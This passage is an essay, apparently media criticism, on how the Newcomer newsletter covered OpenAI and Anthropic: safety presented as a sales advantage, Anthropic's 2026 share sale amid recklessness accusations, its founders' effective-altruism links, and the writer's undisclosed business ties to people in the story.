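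*OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Shows the Power of Perceptions in the AI Race*, an early December 2025 issue of the Newcomer newsletter, presents safety as a commercial advantage. Altman had just told OpenAI's staff to delay some projects and concentrate on improving its main models, because Google and Anthropic were attracting the attention. The issue attributes Anthropic's success with business customers to its "we're safer" message and a model that was especially good at coding. It argues that perceptions mattered a lot because the leading companies had nearly equal technology. The newsletter's words may not be Eric Newcomer's own.

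An investor can use that analysis without knowing whether Anthropic's models are safer, since what matters for sales is whether customers believe they are. But if that belief is wrong, people who never bought anything from the company may be harmed. The 2025 issue is narrower on this point than the 2023 article, in which Newcomer at least asked what the public should want.

Newton (2026) responded to the same suspicion differently in *The AI safety vibe shift*, published in the newsletter Platformer. Newton accepted that AI companies are poor messengers about danger, because critics can fairly accuse them of marketing or of seeking rules that suit them, but still urged readers to take the warnings seriously. The subject had a mass audience by then, and a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, drew 159 million views.

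When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, both its value and the danger of its work were at issue. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, released a statement attacking the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it.

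### Anthropic, effective altruism and Newcomer's conflicts of interest

Anthropic's links to effective altruism matter because Newcomer used its founders' departure from OpenAI as evidence against Altman. If they left because they shared Toner and McCauley's outlook, the same ideology might have led to both their departure and Altman's firing. Their departure would then do little to support the case for firing him.

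Anthropic plays down its links to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she does not identify with the term and considers it somewhat outdated. Yet she is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement.

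So the two groups overlapped, and Newcomer's readers could have judged his evidence better had they known that. The evidence still has some value. Shared beliefs might explain why Dario Amodei cared so much about the terms of the Microsoft deal, but they can't explain Altman's denial, which Amodei recorded in his notes.

The article also leaves out Newcomer's business ties to people in the story. Daniela Amodei and D'Angelo had spoken at his first summit, and Altman had come to a speakers' dinner that week. Because these people were on different sides, the ties are unlikely to explain the position he took.

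His later coverage is more exposed to the problem, because a conference that sells access to executives depends on those executives continuing to attend. Dario Amodei's appearance in November 2026, for example, was due a week before Anthropic's share sale. Advertising also appears close to the journalism. In the notes for the November 2023 interviews, an advertisement for Oracle's cloud service and Nvidia's AI training service comes just before the accounts of what Hoffman, Khosla, Ghodsi and Rao said.

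Even so, the text shows little sign of deference. In the same notes, Newcomer teased Hoffman, a Microsoft director and early OpenAI donor, for being unconcerned about "er, his own companies" having too much power. If the events do influence the coverage, it is more likely through the choice of speakers and subjects, since a summit audience of founders and investors will hear more about valuations than about harm to people who aren't there.

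Disclosure would help readers judge this. Newton opens the 2026 column by saying that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and he links to a longer ethics statement. Newcomer has been frank in his anniversary posts about who pays him, but someone who followed a link to the OpenAI article in November 2023 would not have learned that one of the four directors had spoken at his conference.
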